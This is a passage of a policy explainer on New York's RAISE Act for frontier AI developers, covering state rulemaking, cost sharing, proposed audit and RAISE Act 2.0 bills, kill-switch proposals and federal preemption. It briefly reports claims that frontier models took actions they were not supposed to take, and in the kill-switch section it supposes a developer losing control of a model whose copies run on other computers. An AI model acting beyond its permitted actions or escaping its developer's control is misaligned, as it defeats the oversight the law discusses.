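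This route covers incident reports only, so Hudson's other duties would stay the same.

### What DIGIT could add by regulation

Section 1429 allows DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the Act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It lists three examples: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and delivery of frameworks to DIGIT. The first could fill a gap, because the initial incident report is short and developers do not have to amend it. A rule could require Hudson to explain, a month later, what had caused an incident and what Hudson had changed. The second could mean either plans for sharing information or a requirement that developers share their plans.

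Davis Wright Tremaine describes DFS's rulemaking and enforcement authority under the Act as broad. That is a fair description of the power to require information, since DIGIT could ask for a good deal that the legislature did not list. DIGIT is much less likely to have the power to restrict models directly by rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's ban on smoking in many public places because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The legislature repealed the RAISE Act's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, so a DIGIT rule that restored it would be open to the same objection.

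Under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency proposing a rule must publish it in the State Register, a weekly official publication, and normally give the public at least 60 days to comment. If the agency then makes substantial changes, it must publish the revised version and allow at least 45 more days. An agency can skip the wait by adopting an emergency rule if it finds that public health, safety or general welfare requires one. The emergency rule can take effect at once but lasts no more than 90 days unless the agency renews it.

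To adopt an ordinary rule by 1 January, DIGIT would have had to publish a proposal by about 2 November, because the comment period lasts 60 days. A proposal in the issue of 9 December could not become final before 7 February. DIGIT may also lack the power to finish a rule before the law takes effect, because the chapter amendment has no clause like the one in many New York laws that lets an agency make the necessary rules early.

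It is unclear whether DIGIT has proposed or adopted any rules. Chip Dispatch mentions none in its account of the portal, but this is weak evidence, because an agency can publish a proposal in the State Register without press coverage. The Act can start without rules, because its main duties are in the statute and section 1428 already lets DIGIT decide the form and required contents of the disclosure statement. But until DIGIT adopts rules, companies will have to resolve many of the Act's ambiguities themselves, including when the 72-hour period starts.

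### Who pays for the office

Large frontier developers must cover the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs, in "pro rata" (proportional) shares. The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, so DFS could divide the cost equally, or by revenue, computing power or the number of frontier models each company has.

How DFS divides the cost would make a large difference to what each company pays. Suppose that administering the Act costs $8 million a year and that eight companies qualify as large frontier developers. If DFS split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If DFS instead divided it by revenue, and the eight had combined revenue of $400 billion, Hudson, with $4 billion, would pay 1% of the total, or $80,000. A company with $200 billion would pay half, or $4 million. Under an equal split, a company's bill would also rise whenever another left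 the group. If two dropped out and costs stayed the same, the remaining six would each pay about $1.33 million.

DIGIT's wider remit could cause disputes over the total charged to developers. The RAISE Act lets DFS charge them only for administering the Act, so they should not have to pay for DIGIT's work on social media or algorithmic pricing. DFS would have to split shared costs between the two kinds of work, including rent, computer systems and the time of employees who do both.

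It is unclear whether DFS has published a formula or sent any bills. This matters for the start date because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without "paying the required share". A developer can hardly pay an amount nobody has calculated, so it probably owes nothing until DFS sends a bill. The Act does not state this, and a careful developer would ask DIGIT to confirm it before 1 January.

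## What has Bores said about enforcement, and how might the law change?

Alex Bores, a Democrat and former engineer at the software company Palantir, represents part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly and sponsored the RAISE Act there. In 2026 he ran for Representative Jerry Nadler's open congressional seat and lost the primary. His current Assembly term ends on 31 December, the day before the Act's duties begin. It is unclear whether he will hold public office after that.

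On 15 September, Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to unite AI advocacy groups around a shared minimum agenda, Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*. Who Decides had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores also sponsored a law restricting chatbots for minors, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October.

### What Bores has said about the Act

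Bores has said little in public about how New York should enforce the RAISE Act. Most of his statements since December 2025 are about the Act's opponents or the case for regulating AI at all.

Bores presented the version that Hochul agreed to sign as a win. In a statement of 19 December 2025, which Rubin reprinted in *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*, he called it "the strongest AI transparency law in the country" and said it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways". He did not mention the concessions in the agreed rewrite, which cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the changes as "certain clarifications", although they replaced the whole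 text. New York did go further than California on reporting deadlines, registration and rulemaking, but it did less for whistleblowers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so Bores's ranking may be out of date.

In the same statement, Bores predicted "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". Gounardes's press release that day, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the Act "a new floor for AI safety". Both sponsors evidently expected to seek further legislation. It is unclear whether Bores has commented on RAISE Act 2.0, which Gounardes introduced in October with a different Assembly member.

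Bores made his clearest remark on federal preemption (federal law overriding state law) in June 2025, before the Act was signed. He told the public radio station WRVO (2025) that "in many ways AI policy should be at the federal level", but that the federal government had done nothing and states could experiment in the meantime. In his December statement he claimed to have defeated President Trump's attempt to stop the Act through executive action. That claim was premature, because Trump's executive order set up a task force to sue states, and the task force could still sue New York.

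Bores seems not to have commented publicly on the choice of DFS, the lower penalties or outside audits. He stood beside Hochul, Gounardes and Attorney General James at the 21 September 2026 press conference where Hochul introduced DIGIT's deputy director, but Spangler does not quote him.

Bores has said much more about the campaign against him than about enforcement. Leading the Future, a political committee that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz help fund, spent more than $7.6 million opposing him because of the RAISE Act, according to Gioino. The title of his June 2026 op-ed, listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), put the figure at $10 million. Another committee, Public First Action, which had $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him. In September he said that opposition to the Act had always come from "a small subset of Silicon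 Valley" that wanted no AI regulation at all. His account leaves out the White House and some think tanks, whose objections are discussed below.

### Two earlier bills on audits and minimum standards

Gounardes tried to strengthen the Act long before RAISE Act 2.0. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the final text, he introduced two bills that address the same weakness. Each developer writes its own framework, and nobody outside the company has to check whether the developer follows it.

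The first, S10373, would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier once a year. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the verifier would report on:

- whether the developer had followed its framework, and where the framework was too vague to tell;
- whether its redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with what the verifier had found.

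The developer would have to give the verifier its filings with DIGIT, unredacted copies of its published documents, and anything else reasonably necessary. It could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, while DIGIT and the attorney general could inspect the full report. Jordan Wright, a Harlem Assembly member, sponsored a matching bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in July.

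These audits would test only whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were adequate. Suppose Hudson Models, the invented large developer from earlier sections, promised in its framework to run one weak test for bioweapons risk before each release. It would pass the audit if it ran the test every time. Gounardes's second bill, S10456, would address this problem by requiring the DFS office to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), a bill tracker entry. The two bills would work much better together than separately.

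### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0, or S10731, on 29 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026). It goes well beyond the May bills. The table below compares it with the original RAISE Act. Information on the new bill comes from StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) and BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, and information on the original comes from Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The table also uses details from earlier sections.

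| Matter | RAISE Act 2.0 | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years | Frontier developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training |
| Outside checks | State-licensed examiners | None; legislators dropped a yearly audit before passing the bill |
| Risk reviews | Risk assessment every 90 days | Yearly review of the safety protocol |
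| Automated AI research | Quarterly reports | None |
| 72-hour notice | Significant increases in risk or in research automation | Safety incidents |
| Limits on computing power | DIGIT may impose them to reduce catastrophic risk | None |
| Stopping dangerous activity | Attorney general may seek court orders, including limits on deployment in New York | Ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; injunctions |
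| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones |

The bill would restore the original's spending test and the attorney general's express power to seek court orders. Licensed examiners would go further than the audit that legislators dropped in June 2025. The limits on computing power and the reports on automated research are new.

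The spending test would cover well-funded companies that have not released a product. Suppose Catskill Labs, the smaller of the invented developers, spent $1.5 billion over three years while its revenue stayed at $200 million. Under the current Act, it would still have only the lighter duties, with no penalty for ignoring them, but RAISE Act 2.0 would cover it.

The reports on automated research would show how much companies use AI to build more advanced AI. A company whose models do much of its research could improve those models faster than its safety staff can test them. Hudson would have to report four times a year on how much of its research was automated and how much computing power it used, and it would have 72 hours to tell the state about a sharp increase in automation. DIGIT could then limit the computing power Hudson used for training or automated research if necessary to reduce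 catastrophic risk.

The power to seek court orders would be weaker than the original ban in one respect, because the attorney general would have to learn about a danger and persuade a judge to act. A ban applies even if the state doesn't know about the danger. However, a court could stop activities inside a company, not just a release.

Daily penalties would settle how to count a continuing violation. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, whereas the current Act might allow only $1 million. But a $1 million daily fine would be only about 0.5% of Anthropic's recent daily revenue. The main deterrent would be that the fine keeps growing until the company complies.

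None of these bills has become law. In early November, RAISE Act 2.0 was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader. Bills from New York's 2025–26 legislative term lapse when it ends, so Gounardes and Wright would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number after the new legislature sits in January 2027. The May bills would also have to be reintroduced. It is unclear whether Gounardes and Wright have promised to reintroduce RAISE Act 2.0, but introducing such a large bill in late October makes most sense as preparation for 2027. Legislators who consider it that year may not have DIGIT's advice, because the office's first report recommending changes to the Act is not due until January 2028.

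### Arguments over a stronger law

Gounardes argues that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at the advocacy group Encode AI, made a more detailed case to StateScoop. He said every major frontier company had seen its models take actions they were not supposed to take, and that competition was outpacing the science of making such systems safe. Regulators and the public also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, or on employees who risk their careers by speaking up. Snyder said outside researchers in one investigation of the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access to company information.

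That last point is the best argument for licensed examiners. A company that doesn't have to open its records can decide how much an outsider sees, and it is most likely to refuse when the records are embarrassing. The other incidents show that problems are common, but they don't by themselves show that limits on computing power would have prevented them.

Bores told Gioino that 80% of Americans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Gioino cites found a smaller majority, with 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans saying the government has done too little.

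Qualified examiners may be scarce. Snyder says they need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, and people with that background can usually earn far more at the companies. If only a few firms can do the work, each will depend on a handful of clients and may hesitate to criticize them. S10373 would address this by phasing in its requirements. Until 2029, a developer could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. DIGIT would have until July 2028 to write accreditation rules, which could bar verifiers' employees from joining a frontier developer for some time after leaving the verifier. It is unclear whether RAISE Act 2.0 has a similar delay. The state's new research center at Binghamton University could also help train examiners.

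The AI industry is divided, as the money on both sides of Bores's primary showed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to Gioino. RAISE Act 2.0 would not require approval for each model, but a power to limit computing could have a similar effect on a company that needed the computing to finish a model. Executives' views have moved since then. In September 2026 leaders of several major AI companies called for the whole industry to slow down, as Spangler reported, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that wants its competitors to slow down too has some reason to accept a legal limit on all of them, though probably not one set by a single state.

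Critics of state regulation have objected to giving officials so much power. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written about the original bill, argued that the bill expanded that power at the expense of legislative oversight. This criticism is weak against the final Act, which gives DIGIT no power to stop anything, but stronger against RAISE Act 2.0, because an office with one publicly announced full-time employee would decide when a multibillion-dollar company must use fewer chips. Supporters can reply that the legislature would be granting the power openly, by statute, and that companies could challenge DIGIT's decisions in court. A precise test for when DIGIT may use the power would answer the criticism better than either of those replies.

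The White House objects that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation, as an official wrote to Spangler. New York has a good reply for now, because most of the current Act copies California's law. When she signed the Act, Hochul called it part of "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. RAISE Act 2.0 would weaken that reply unless California adopted similar rules.

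### Hochul's "kill switch" remarks

At the September press conference, Hochul said that New York could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. She does not seem to have proposed a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had recently proposed a kill switch, as had Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The representatives' bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system.

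A kill switch would address a different problem from the court orders in RAISE Act 2.0. A judge can order Hudson to shut down a model, but the order is useless if Hudson has lost control of the model or if copies are running on other companies' computers. A working switch helps only if Hudson agrees to use it or can be compelled to. New York would probably need a new statute to require a kill switch, because DIGIT's current rulemaking power mainly covers information.

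### The federal threat

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the Act, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Spangler reported that the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that Rubin quotes, the order also directed the federal government to withhold funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The think tank considers the order unconstitutional.

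An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot itself annul a state law. To override the RAISE Act against New York's wishes, Congress would have to pass a statute that displaced it, or a court would have to find that it violated the Constitution or an existing federal law. Until one of those things happens, companies must comply. New York could also decide to weaken the Act because of the threat to funding.

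Congress has considered at least two drafts that would override state laws. One House draft from June 2026 would reportedly suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* indicates that it had support from both parties but faced obstacles. If such a suspension began on 1 March 2027, New York could not enforce the affected parts of the Act until March 2030. Which parts are affected would depend on the draft's exact wording. A requirement to publish a framework for managing risks during training looks like a rule on model development, but a requirement to report an accident at a customer's factory may not.

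The second draft came from Senate negotiators in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. It would also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. New York can't block a model under the current Act, so this trade could leave the public better protected if federal officials used the power, whereas suspending state laws without replacing them would leave a gap in protection.

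It is unclear how far either draft has advanced since then, but neither appears to have become law. New York's preparations in November suggest that officials expect the Act to take effect on schedule.

It is also unclear whether anyone has sued to block the RAISE Act. Spangler mentioned no lawsuit against it in September, but the task force or a developer could have filed one since. A developer could sue before being fined, because federal courts can hear a challenge to a law before the state enforces it if the threat of enforcement is credible.

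A challenger would probably rely on two constitutional arguments. One is that the Act burdens commerce between states, since developers do much of their training outside New York. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. New York can therefore defend conditions on models offered to New Yorkers more easily than a limit on computing in a Texas data center, which RAISE Act 2.0 might allow.

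The other argument is that forcing companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk violates their freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. That decision does not bind federal courts in New York, and a judge might see a safety framework as closer to an ordinary product disclosure. The argument is weakest against confidential incident reports, in which a company describes events to the state without having to take a public position.
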